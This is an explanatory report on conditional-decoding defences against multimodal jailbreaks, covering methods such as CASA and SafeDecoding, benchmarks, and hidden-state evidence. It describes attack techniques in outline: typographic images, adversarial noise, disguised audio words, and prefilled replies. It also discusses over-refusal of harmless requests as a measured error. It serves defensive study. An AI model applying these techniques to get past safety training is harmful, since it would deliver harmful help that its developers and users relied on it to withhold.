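# Conditional decoding as a defence against multimodal jailbreaks: what it changes and what it costs

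## What is a multimodal jailbreak, and what is conditional decoding?

Conditional decoding is a family of defences against harmful answers from language models. The model, or a small check attached to it, judges whether a request or a half-written answer is harmful, and that judgment affects which words the model writes next. Much of the recent work concerns multimodal models, which take images, audio or video as input as well as text. Many of these models refuse a harmful request in plain text but answer it when part of the request arrives as a picture or a recording. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give a harmful answer that it was trained not to give.

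This report takes the term "conditional decoding" from *Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding* (Kumar, Peri and colleagues, 2026). Their method, CASA (Classification Augmented with Safety Attention), makes the model produce a safety label, a special token for safe or unsafe, before it answers. Related ideas had circulated under other names for about two years.

### From a picture to the next word

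Multimodal models typically have three parts, as Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, describe them: an encoder, an adapter and an ordinary language model. The encoder is a network, trained beforehand, that turns pixels or sound into vectors (lists of numbers). The adapter converts those vectors into the kind that the language model uses for its own words. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *CoCA*, write the path of an image $x_v$ in two steps:

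$$Z_v = \mathcal{V}(x_v), \qquad H_v = \mathcal{F}_{proj}(Z_v)$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the encoder and $\mathcal{F}_{proj}$ the adapter. The adapter may be as simple as a single linear layer. The system then joins the image vectors $H_v$ to the vectors for the written text, and the language model handles the whole as one sequence. A recording takes the same route through an audio encoder. Some systems work differently, as Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, point out: a separate expert model first translates the picture or the sound into language.

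Zeng and colleagues argue for putting a defence at the text generator mainly because the same generator produces the answer to every kind of input. One check on its output could in principle cover harm whatever the input.

The generator works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It begins with prompt processing, a single pass over the input (papers call it the prefill stage). At each layer of the network the model represents the text so far by a vector called the hidden state. From the last of these it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

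$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while top-k decoding draws at random from the k most probable.

Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful question, and its first token can be only one of three. A defence raises the logit of "Sorry" by 2 and leaves the other two logits unchanged.

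| Token | Logit | Probability | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3 | 66.5% | 3 | 25.9% |
| Sorry | 2 | 24.5% | 4 | 70.5% |
| The | 1 | 9.0% | 1 | 3.5% |

Adding 2 to a logit multiplies that token's odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, whatever the other tokens are. Here that is enough to turn a likely answer into a likely refusal. If "Sorry" had started at −3, the same shift would have raised its probability only from 0.2% to 1.6%. So shifting logits works only where the model already gives refusal an appreciable probability. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that in the text models they attacked, words that open a refusal were often still among the top-ranked tokens, although words that open a compliant answer had most of the probability. The opening also strongly influences the rest of the response, because every later token depends on the tokens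 already written.

### The classes of attack

The survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues gives a formal definition of a jailbreak. The attacker looks for inputs $x$ that solve

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}\left[S_{harm}(M(x))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_{tox}(x) < \epsilon$$

where $S_{harm}$ scores the harmfulness of the output of the model $M$, and $S_{tox}$ scores how toxic the input looks on its face. The constraint separates a jailbreak from a bluntly harmful question: the input has to look innocent enough to pass. Images and sound give an attacker more places to hide things.

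One class puts the harmful words into the image as drawn text, which papers call typography, while the written question only refers to the image. Another uses an image generator to make a picture of the harmful subject. Attackers also combine the two, with the picture above the words. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared all three with the same questions as plain text. It measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. (Some papers count any answer that is not a refusal, which is a looser test.) Eight of the benchmark's 13 scenarios ask for plainly harmful help. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model LLaVA-1.5, a simple average of the paper's figures over those eight is 11% for plain text, 16% with a generated picture, 55% with drawn text and 56% with both. The drawn words account for most of the increase. The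 generated picture alone had little effect on average, and it lowered the rate in two scenarios, malware and pornography.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models resist jailbreaks better even without an added defence. Zeng and colleagues measured attack success rates for undefended models on most of the same benchmark and found 38% for LLaVA-1.5, 15% for Qwen2.5-VL and under 3% for Qwen3-VL.

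An attacker can also use adversarial noise, which changes the pixels of an image by amounts too small for a person to notice. The attacker chooses the changes using the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. This normally requires access to the model's internals. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, describe how an attacker without that access can develop the input on a similar model and then use it on the target.

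Audio attacks put a disguised harmful word in a recording and refer to it in the written question. Kumar and colleagues found this to be the most effective multimodal attack they tried on undefended models. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes text, images, audio and video, failed to refuse 81% of these requests, compared with 37% to 38% on two image benchmarks.

In some attacks, the image or recording also contributes nothing to the jailbreak. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) paired jailbreak texts written for text-only models with images. The texts still worked, whether the image was blank, random noise or an ordinary photograph. A defence that inspects only the image would miss all of these attacks. Finally, in a prefilled-answer attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. This requires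 an interface that lets the user write part of the reply.

Real attacks mix these classes. *Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that pairs an openly malicious question with a generated picture containing adversarial noise.

### Conditional decoding and its designs

In conditional decoding, a safety judgment about the input or the partial answer controls which tokens the model generates next. An external filter instead accepts or rejects a complete request or answer. Ordinary safety fine-tuning trains a model on examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but leaves the safety judgment implicit in the model's choice of words.

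Eight methods cover most of the range. SafeDecoding, CoCA and Immune date from 2024. Xu and colleagues built SafeDecoding for text-only models, while CoCA and Immune are multimodal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced SafeCoDe in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*. CASA and SafeSteer followed in 2026. TrajGuard (*TrajGuard*, 2026) and SafeProbing (*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, 2026) both monitor an answer and interrupt it. The eight methods differ in when the safety check runs and what it does to the answer.

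| Method | When the check runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CASA | Before the first token of the answer | Forces a safety label, on which the answer then depends |
| SafeCoDe | Verdict before the first token, adjustment during about the first five | Raises or lowers the logits of refusal words |
| SafeDecoding | During the first few tokens | Shifts probabilities toward those of a copy of the model with extra safety training |
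| CoCA | At every token | Enlarges the change in logits that a safety prompt causes |
| Immune | At every token | Re-ranks candidate tokens with the help of a safety score |
| SafeSteer | At every token | Re-ranks candidate tokens by the score of a probe |
| TrajGuard | Throughout the answer | Stops the answer when the hidden states drift toward harm |
| SafeProbing | While the answer is under way | Stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal |

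A safety prompt is an added instruction for the model to judge whether a request is harmful and refuse it if so. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a model's hidden states.

The timing of a check determines how much evidence it can use. A check before the first token can use only the request, so it can prevent a harmful answer from starting but can't react to one that turns harmful halfway. Checking throughout the answer makes this possible but requires extra computation at many or all steps. Methods that act only on the first few tokens are based on the assumption that a model's opening words determine whether it answers or refuses. Another reason Xu and colleagues stopped early was that they expected a shift at every step to make answers to harmless questions overcautious.

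Other limits depend on what the check does to the output. Immune and SafeSteer choose among the candidates that the model ranks highest, which keeps the text fluent, but if every candidate leads to a harmful answer, they have no safe one to promote. Zeng and colleagues address this in SafeSteer by also adjusting the hidden state right after prompt processing when an input is classified as harmful, to bring safe tokens into the candidate set. Stopping the answer avoids the problem but is blunt. The SafeProbing paper calls its own fixed refusal conservative and leaves partial redaction and safer rewording to later work.

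CoCA is a borderline case of conditional decoding because it has no explicit judgment step. At each token, it computes the logits with and without a safety prompt and adds a multiple of the difference. For a harmless question, the two sets of logits should nearly agree, so little changes. CoCA still fits the definition because the size of the difference serves as an implicit judgment that controls which tokens follow.

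### The same idea under several names

Few papers in this area use the phrase "conditional decoding". Zeng and colleagues call SafeSteer a "decoding-level defense", and Ghosal and colleagues call Immune an "inference-time defense", meaning one that acts while the model is in use. Xu and colleagues write of "safety-aware decoding", as do Chen and colleagues in their survey. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark and toolbox for multimodal attacks and defences, divides defences into off-model ones, which filter inputs or outputs, and on-model ones, which include logit adjustment and fine-tuning.

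These labels differ in scope. "Inference-time defense" is the broadest. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) uses it for adding harmless worked examples to the prompt, which leaves the decoding procedure unchanged. *DoubtProbe* (2026) groups SafeDecoding with SmoothLLM, a method that alters several copies of the input and pools the results. Kumar and colleagues also use "conditional decoding" broadly. Their list of earlier examples includes Circuit Breaker, a training method that alters a model's internal representations to block harmful output. It would not qualify under the definition above, because no separate judgment governs the tokens.

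A method that acts during decoding may still need training. CASA requires fine-tuning on about 16,000 question-and-response pairs, about 6,200 of them with harmful questions. SafeDecoding trains its second copy of the model on refusals to 36 harmful queries. SafeSteer fits only its probe and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while CoCA requires no training.

### The benchmarks

Seven collections of test questions recur in these papers. Three of them measure how often a model gives in to harmful requests.

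MM-SafetyBench contains 1,680 questions, each paired with three images (a generated picture, drawn text, and both combined), which makes 5,040 pairs. Its 13 scenarios include fraud and hate speech, but also two political topics and legal, financial and health advice, where the questions are mostly harmless in themselves. On the five political and advice scenarios, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 was already counted as failing between 79% and 95% of the questions when they were asked as plain text, so an average over all 13 scenarios partly measures whether a model gives advice. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), which introduced an earlier defence called ECSO, used only eight scenarios because even text-only models did badly on the rest.

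JailBreakV-28K contains 28,000 cases covering 16 safety policies. Luo and colleagues took the 5,000 jailbreak texts that had worked on the most text models and paired each with four kinds of image, then added 8,000 image-based attacks. Papers often list the set under visual jailbreaks, as Kumar and colleagues do, but that heading is misleading because 20,000 of the cases are text attacks with an image alongside.

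FigStep consists of 500 harmful questions that its makers turned into images of text.

Two benchmarks test judgment in context. MSSBench, from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), pairs the same innocent-looking request with a safe scene and a dangerous one. For example, a question about how to run faster is harmless in a park but alarming at the edge of a cliff. The benchmark has 1,960 image-and-request pairs, half of them safe, with 1,200 for a chat assistant and 760 for an assistant that acts in a physical setting. The harm is situational, meaning that it arises only from the text and image together. Nobody has disguised anything, so these are not jailbreaks in the strict sense. MOSSBench, from *MOSSBench* (2024), tests for the opposite error, over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. All its requests are harmless, but their images might trigger a refusal. They fall into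 three categories: exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation.

MSSBench scores need careful interpretation, because a model can apparently tell two scenes apart when it has to label them and still answer both in the same way. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of such benchmarks, had the small model LFM2.5-VL-3B answer 150 of MSSBench's paired requests freely, with no safety instruction. The answers flagged a danger in 24.7% of the unsafe scenes and 26.0% of the safe ones, a difference within the margin of error. Yet in an example pair from the audit, the same model's label score was far higher for the unsafe scene than for the safe one.

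The last two collections contain no attacks and are used to measure whether a defended model is still useful. MM-Vet has 218 open questions that test recognition, reading text in images, knowledge, language generation, spatial awareness and mathematics, and GPT-4 grades the answers. MME has about 2,374 multiple-choice questions in 14 perception and cognition subtasks.

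## Why do models answer harmful requests they can recognise?

CASA, SafeSteer and several related defences build on the observation that a multimodal model's hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests, even when the model answers the harmful ones. If so, a defence only has to turn this existing difference into a refusal, without teaching the model what harm is. How well this works depends heavily on what the difference consists of, and the evidence on that is weaker than the papers' wording suggests.

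### Harmful and harmless requests in the hidden states

Kumar and colleagues took the last-layer hidden states of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni for harmful and harmless questions and reduced each one to two numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. When plotted, the harmful and harmless questions fall in separate regions. Yet the same model, undefended, failed to refuse 42% of harmful questions wrapped in text jailbreaks, as well as most of the audio attacks described earlier. Kumar and colleagues then added a safety prompt, partly to test whether an instruction would make the model use the information in its hidden states. The prompt helped a little, reducing failures from 42% to 40% on the text jailbreaks and from 81% to 68% on the audio attacks.

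Zeng and colleagues ran a more detailed version on Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion). They took 200 harmless samples from MM-Vet and 200 harmful ones from the illegal-activity scenario of MM-SafetyBench. Of the harmful samples, 50 had a generated picture, 50 had drawn text, 50 had both, and 50 were plain-text questions with a blank image. The team recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, and found a distinct margin between harmful and harmless inputs.

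They also followed the first few output tokens, where hidden states that led to harmful answers lay closer to the harmless side than those that led to refusals. This is not very surprising, because the last token's hidden state determines the next word. A state that leads to "Sure" has to differ from one that leads to "Sorry", whatever the request was about.

The papers disagree about which layers separate harmful from harmless inputs most clearly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, plotted hidden states from successive layers of MiniGPT-v2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Harmful and harmless inputs were mixed in the early layers, separated around layer 15, and mixed again in the deepest layers. Zeng and colleagues saw the separation grow with depth, so they used the final layer. The plots come from different models, which may fully explain the disagreement.

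### A weaker signal when the harm is in the picture

In the plots by Zeng and colleagues, harmful requests with a generated picture lie closer to the harmless cluster than plain-text harmful requests do. They attribute this to part of the harmful meaning moving into the picture, which leaves less of it explicit for the language model. Their attack results for the undefended models fit this explanation. On the other MM-SafetyBench scenarios, Qwen2.5-VL complied with 11% of the plain-text questions and 23% of those with a generated picture, while Qwen3-VL complied with 0.5% and 5.7%.

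Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measured something slightly different: how strongly each layer leans toward refusing. They collected words that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and built a vector $r$ with a 1 for each of those words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. The model's output matrix $W$ normally converts the final hidden state into logits. Applying it to the hidden state $h_\ell$ of every layer $\ell$ gives a score for each:

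$$F_\ell = \cos(h_\ell W,\; r)$$

A high score means the layer points toward refusal words. Direct harmful requests scored high across the layers, both in plain text and with a matching generated picture. Jailbreak versions scored lower and peaked later, and those with generated pictures peaked latest of all. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the extra work of turning a picture into language delays the safety signal. But in their own curves, a direct request kept its strong signal when a picture came with it, so the problem seems to arise when the model has to piece the harmful meaning together from picture and text. The link between $F_\ell$ and attack success should also be discounted somewhat, because $F_\ell$ measures refusal vocabulary rather than harmfulness, and a model whose last layers point away from "sorry" is unlikely to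 produce that word.

Liu and colleagues, who built SafeCoDe, used a simpler test to check whether the picture affects refusal at all. They replaced every image in MSSBench and MOSSBench with a blank one and ran the undefended models again. On MSSBench, a model scores by answering in the safe scene and refusing in the dangerous one, so a model that ignores the picture gets about 50%.

| Model | MSSBench accuracy, real images | MSSBench accuracy, blank images | MOSSBench refusals, real images | MOSSBench refusals, blank images |
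|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.29% | 52.27% | 5.02% | 6.37% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.76% | 51.05% | 7.33% | 11.67% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 51.55% | 51.55% | 13.67% | 17.53% |
| Idefics-9B | 50.76% | 50.85% | 18.33% | 22.20% |

On MSSBench, the images made almost no difference to refusals. In the chat half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL refused 7.33% of requests set in dangerous scenes, and the same share when the image was removed. It was judging the text, which was harmless on its own. The test can't show whether the model missed the danger or recognised it and answered anyway, since both produce the same score.

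In the MOSSBench columns, by contrast, all four models refused more of the harmless requests once the pictures were removed. Liu and colleagues call the changes marginal, but LLaVA-1.6's refusals rose by more than half. So real pictures do affect refusal somewhat, at least by making models more likely to answer when the written request sounds alarming.

The models can still read images, because they couldn't otherwise answer questions whose harmful words appear only there. The blank-image result suggests that refusal depends mostly on the written request, and attacks that move the harmful words into a picture exploit that dependence.

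### From recognition to refusal

Part of the explanation lies in how safety training works. The refusals in the training examples nearly all open the same way. The probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is a product over its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x)$$

The probability of a refusal is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Training raises this product, but the probabilities of the first few tokens have the most room to rise, because once a response begins "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is likely to follow even without safety training. Kumar and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2025) for the finding that the effects of safety fine-tuning concentrate in the first few tokens. Ordinary refusal examples also never show a harmful answer that starts and then stops, so they don't teach the model to stop after it has started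 one.

Kumar and colleagues tested this directly by prefilling the opening of a compliant reply to 176 harmful questions. The undefended 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni failed to refuse 65% of them after two prefilled tokens and 85% after twelve. With ordinary safety fine-tuning, it failed to refuse 48% after two tokens, 16% after four, 35% after nine and 67% after twelve. Each length used a single fixed opening, so the dip at four tokens suggests that the wording matters as well as the length.

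Zeng and colleagues came to a similar view while studying a defence. They varied the number of output tokens over which their probe re-ranked the candidates, up to 20, and found that re-ranking over more tokens did not significantly improve safety. Harmful and harmless outputs also became harder to separate as the answer went on.

Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Safety Reminder* that some models start to comply with a harmful request and then add a warning or a refusal towards the end, which they call "delayed safety awareness". They recorded where refusal wording appeared in the answers of two safety-trained models on two harmful datasets, and found that it became concentrated near the end as they allowed longer answers. They suggest two causes. A model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it, but as it writes about the picture, it turns the picture's content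 into text, which it is better at judging.

This is hard to reconcile with the cluster plots. If the hidden states already separate harmful from harmless requests before the first token, then only the refusal is late, whereas Tang and colleagues think the awareness itself develops gradually. The position of the refusal wording can't settle this, and a closing warning may be little more than habit, since chatbots often end risky advice with a disclaimer. One result does count against a clean early separation. When Tang and colleagues first inserted a trained prompt into half-written answers, the models often refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The researchers attributed this to hidden states that did not distinguish the two well enough, and added a training objective to separate them more.

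The vision encoder may also weaken refusal. The language model learned to refuse from text, so its training tied refusal to the kind of hidden states that harmful text produces. An adapter fits image vectors to the language model only approximately. Kumar and colleagues cite Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) for the claim that this mismatch leads the combined model to override the language model's safety training. This would explain why the model answers some requests that are recognisably harmful. A harmful picture may produce hidden states that a new classifier could tell apart from harmless ones but that lie outside the region that normally triggers refusal.

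Models may also answer harmful requests because they check for safety too early. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that refusal most depends on are mainly in the early layers. When they disabled the top five, attack success on requests that the model had previously refused rose by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 67 in MiniGPT-v2. They infer that these models check for safety before they have processed the input's meaning, which happens around the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues place the most safety-aware layers of LLaVA-1.6 much later, at 16 to 29. The two results need not conflict, because Jiang and colleagues look for refusal words, and early layers rarely decode into readable words.

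The clearest evidence that recognition and refusal are separate comes from text-only models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares hidden states at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. At the end of the formatting tokens that follow, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. The two groupings don't always agree. The paper also provides causal evidence, which clustering alone can't, by shifting the hidden states along a "harmfulness" direction and along a "refusal" direction. In a task designed to tell the two apart, the shifts had opposite effects on the model's replies.

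### What the clusters could be showing instead

Two clusters show that two sets of inputs differ in some way. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, MM-Vet's questions are about ordinary images, while the harmful samples all concern crime and come from another benchmark with its own style of picture and question. A model that detected only the topic of crime, or only a typed phrase in the image, could produce the same plot. Wang, Ma and colleagues also drew their harmful and harmless inputs from different datasets. Kumar and colleagues state in their caption that both kinds of question come from a test set that they elsewhere describe as 176 unambiguously harmful questions, so it is unclear where the harmless ones came from.

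The type of image alone could explain why image-borne harm lies nearer the harmless cluster. The MM-Vet questions came with real images and the plain-text harmful questions came with blank ones, so a harmful question with a generated scene resembles an MM-Vet item in one more respect than a harmful question with a blank image does. Zeng and colleagues also drew their maps with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but does not reliably preserve the distance between clusters.

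A proper control would use matched pairs of requests that have the same topic, sentence form and picture style and differ only in whether an answer would do harm. It would also test a classifier on datasets not used in its training, and compare it with one trained only on surface features such as individual words.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran most of these checks on text-only models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their probes classified requests from familiar datasets with at least 98% accuracy. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without access to hidden states, usually scored above 95% on the same task. On two unseen sets of harmful requests, the probes classified between 0% and 43% as harmful.

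In a further test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so a question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to break up the familiar sentence pattern, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had largely learned how harmful benchmark requests are phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

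These results undermine probes trained in the usual way, but they don't show that hidden states contain no information about harm. A classifier learns whichever cue most easily separates its training examples, so if phrasing is enough to separate them, it need not learn anything about harm itself. Training on pairs of harmful and harmless requests with matched phrasing would remove this shortcut. The steering experiments described above suggest that hidden states do contain information about harm itself, at least in text models.

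The controls are less complete for multimodal models. Jiang and colleagues tested their refusal score on XSTest, a text-only set whose harmless prompts are written to sound dangerous. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For LLaVA-1.6 it fell from 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, with MM-Vet as the harmless comparison, to 0.868 on XSTest. The lack of pictures does not explain the drop, because AUROC was 0.976 on another text-only set with ordinary harmless questions. Harmful and harmless prompts were harder to separate when they were more alike, though AUROC stayed well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

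SafeSteer offers some indirect evidence in the other direction. The defended models refused fewer of the harmless requests in VLGuard, a separate benchmark, and Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate fell from 21% to 15%. Refusals should have risen if the probe had simply learned to flag anything unlike MM-Vet.

Situational harm is the hardest case, since neither the picture nor the text looks suspicious alone. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, found that vision-language models read each part reliably but often failed to connect them, and that their verdicts changed little when a detail was altered that should have reversed them. Training detectors on labelled examples improved their results on data from the same source, but they transferred poorly to other kinds of harm. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, tested safety-tuned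 models on matched inputs and found that such harm could be read almost perfectly from the hidden states, but that this signal did not control whether the model refused. On that evidence, a defence has to connect the signal to refusal, and learn that connection from examples varied enough that it can't rely on phrasing or picture style to identify harm.

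## How does a model label a request before answering it?

CASA makes the model generate a safety label before it answers, which connects the signal in the hidden states to refusal. Kumar and colleagues fine-tune the model to produce this label and respond in line with it. They also add an attention module that pushes the label toward unsafe when it detects harm in the prompt. Their own ablation suggests that the module matters more than the label.

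### Training the label

The method starts from ordinary safety fine-tuning, which trains the model on pairs of a request $x$ and a desired response $y$, either a refusal or a helpful answer. The loss on each pair is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to $y$. A weight β, which Kumar and colleagues set to 0.7, balances the pairs with harmful requests against those with harmless ones.

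CASA puts the correct label $s$ in front of each response, so the loss splits into two terms:

$$-\log P(s, y \mid x) = -\log P(s \mid x) \;-\; \log P(y \mid x, s)$$

The first term trains the model to classify requests, and the second trains it to write a suitable response after the label. In ordinary fine-tuning, the opening word has to both convey the decision and begin the response, as "Sorry" does in a refusal.

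CASA's roughly 16,000 training pairs are all text, so it learns nothing directly about pictures or recordings. It depends on harmful content producing similar hidden states whether it arrives as text, a picture or a recording. Plots by Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is only partly true, because requests with harmful pictures lay nearer the harmless ones.

In all three harmful examples that Kumar and colleagues show, the CASA model follows the unsafe label with the same one-sentence apology. A short, fixed reply is easy to learn and gives the model little opportunity to start answering the request.

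Fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model. Kumar and colleagues use low-rank adapters, which freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and add a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\, BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension $r$ is 8, and α is 32. CASA has about 27 million trainable parameters on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and 58 million on the 7-billion-parameter one, under 1% of each model. Each update uses a total of 64 examples across four graphics processors, so one pass over the data takes about 250 updates.

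### The safety attention module

The label logits come from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which has to summarise everything before it. The safety attention module instead uses the hidden state of every token in the prompt. Its query is a stored vector, the embedding of a sentence that warns of harmful content. The module compares this query with the hidden states through cross-attention and reduces the result to a single score $v$ between 0 and 1. Training moved the score toward 1 for harmful requests and toward 0 for harmless ones. The module runs once, before the answer starts.

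The score then rescales the two label logits, $z_u$ for unsafe and $z_s$ for safe:

$$z_u' = v\,z_u, \qquad z_s' = (1-v)\,z_s$$

Suppose the model's own logits are 2 for unsafe and 4 for safe. Softmax over those two labels gives unsafe a probability of 12%, so the model would let the request through. If the module scores the prompt at $v = 0.9$, the logits become 1.8 and 0.4, and the probability of unsafe rises to 80%.

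When both logits are positive, unsafe is the more likely label if $v$ exceeds $z_s/(z_u+z_s)$, which is 0.67 here. If the safe logit had been 20 rather than 4, a score of 0.9 would not have been enough. Even a score of 0.5, which halves both logits and keeps their order, raises the probability of unsafe from 12% to 27%.

Multiplying logits is an odd choice here because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying logits by different factors makes their absolute level matter, and the effect can reverse when the logits are negative. The cases below all use $v = 0.9$, a strong sign of harm.

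| Unsafe logit | Safe logit | Unsafe before scaling | Scaled logits | Unsafe after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12% | 1.8 and 0.4 | 80% |
| −4 | −2 | 12% | −3.6 and −0.2 | 3% |
| −2 | −4 | 88% | −1.8 and −0.4 | 20% |
| −2 | 4 | 0.2% | −1.8 and 0.4 | 10% |

The first two rows start from the same initial belief, but the same warning raises it in one row and lowers it in the other. In the third row, the model's initial label was correct and the module's score supported it, but multiplying the two gives the wrong result. In the last row, no score could change the label to unsafe, because a negative logit times $v$ is never above zero and a positive logit times $1-v$ is never below zero.

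Training probably keeps this from happening often. For a harmful request with $v$ near 1, the scaled safe logit is close to 0, so training reduces the loss by pushing the unsafe logit above 0. It likewise pushes the safe logit above 0 for harmless requests. But training has this effect on requests like those in the training set, and jailbreaks are designed to be unlike them. Adding $\log v$ to the unsafe logit and $\log(1-v)$ to the safe one would avoid the problem, because it multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by $v/(1-v)$ whatever the logits are. In this example, the odds would be multiplied by 9, raising the probability of "unsafe" from 12% to 55%.

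CASA also places a stop-gradient between the score and the logits, which passes values forward through the network but blocks the learning signal from travelling back. The scaled logit is a product of two learned quantities. Without the stop-gradient, training could reduce one loss by adjusting either quantity, and either might stop improving once the other separated the training examples well enough. With it, training adjusts the score and the model's own label logits separately.

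Kumar and colleagues tested how much the module adds by leaving it out of the 3-billion-parameter version. Without a safety prompt, failures to refuse rose from 2% to 62% on the audio attacks, from 5% to 13% on JailBreakV, and from 9% to 27% on MM-SafetyBench. Ordinary safety fine-tuning, which uses no label, did better than the label alone on both image benchmarks, with failure rates of 8% and 15%. On images, then, labelling the request first beat ordinary fine-tuning only when the module was included. It is less clear why the module helps so much with audio. A plausible reason is that a disguised word occupies only a few tokens of a long prompt, and a step that examines every token can detect information that the final hidden state has lost.

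The abstract describes CASA as working without an external classifier or an auxiliary head (an extra output layer trained for classification). That is true of the label, which the model generates from its normal vocabulary. The description is harder to reconcile with the attention module, an added, trained component that, like a classifier, maps a prompt to a harm score between 0 and 1.

### Choosing the label

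For the first step of inference, CASA sets the probability of every token except the two labels to zero, so the model has to pick one of them. Without this mask, a prompt that dictates how the reply must begin could lead the model to skip the label. After the first step, the mask is removed and the model writes the rest of the reply as usual.

The paper is ambiguous about how the score is used at this point. The equations above multiply the logits by $v$ and $1-v$, but in describing inference, Kumar and colleagues write that the scaling factor replaces the label logits. Taken literally, this would make the two logits $v$ and $1-v$, so the model's original logits would not affect the label.

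The difference is large if the system samples the label at random according to its probability. With $v = 0.9$, replacement gives logits of 0.9 and 0.1, which make the probability of unsafe 69%. Even a score of 1 gives only 73%, so at least 27% of harmful requests would get the safe label by chance. CASA let through only a few percent of most attacks, so the team is very unlikely to have used replacement with random sampling, unless the model nearly always refused even after labelling a harmful request safe. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because it picks unsafe whenever the unsafe logit is larger, however small the gap.

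Under greedy choice the two readings still differ on doubtful prompts. With the same logits of 2 and 4 and $v = 0.6$, multiplication gives 1.2 and 1.6, so the label is safe, while replacement gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the label is unsafe. This hardly matters for requests that resemble the training data, because their scores are close to 0 or 1. It does matter for understanding CASA, because if replacement is right, the attention module alone decides the label, and the label logits that fine-tuning was meant to improve have no effect.

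### Earlier tokens in text-only models

Verdict tokens predate CASA. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3 8B to begin each response with one of two new tokens, one for refusing and one for responding. They trace the idea to control codes, tags for style or content on which Keskar and colleagues trained a language model in 2019. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, Jain and colleagues wanted to let an operator adjust how often a model refuses without retraining it, so their system produces the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold $T$ that the operator sets.

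Their refusals also cover much more than harmful requests. The dataset, CoCoNot, includes requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as being unanswerable or asking for a personal opinion. It also has contrast items, which resemble those requests but should be answered. Adding the tokens in training, with no threshold, cut wrongful refusals of the contrast items from 18% to 13%. Including about 1,000 contrast items in the training data had a bigger effect, since a model trained with the tokens but without those items wrongly refused 33%.

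In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model to produce a special token at any point in the conversation where harmful content appears or is about to appear, rather than at a fixed position. This lets the model flag harm in what it has already written, but the flag may come only after some harmful text.

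A third approach treats harmful and harmless requests the same way, so it needs no verdict. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that safety-trained models open their refusals in nearly the same way. They collect a model's refusals to a small set of harmful questions, use GPT-4 to check that each is a real refusal, and count the first tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the first token was "I" every time. It was also "I" for the closed models they checked, including GPT-5.1. Their method, D-STT, forces a token drawn from those counts at the start of every reply, then lets the model continue normally.

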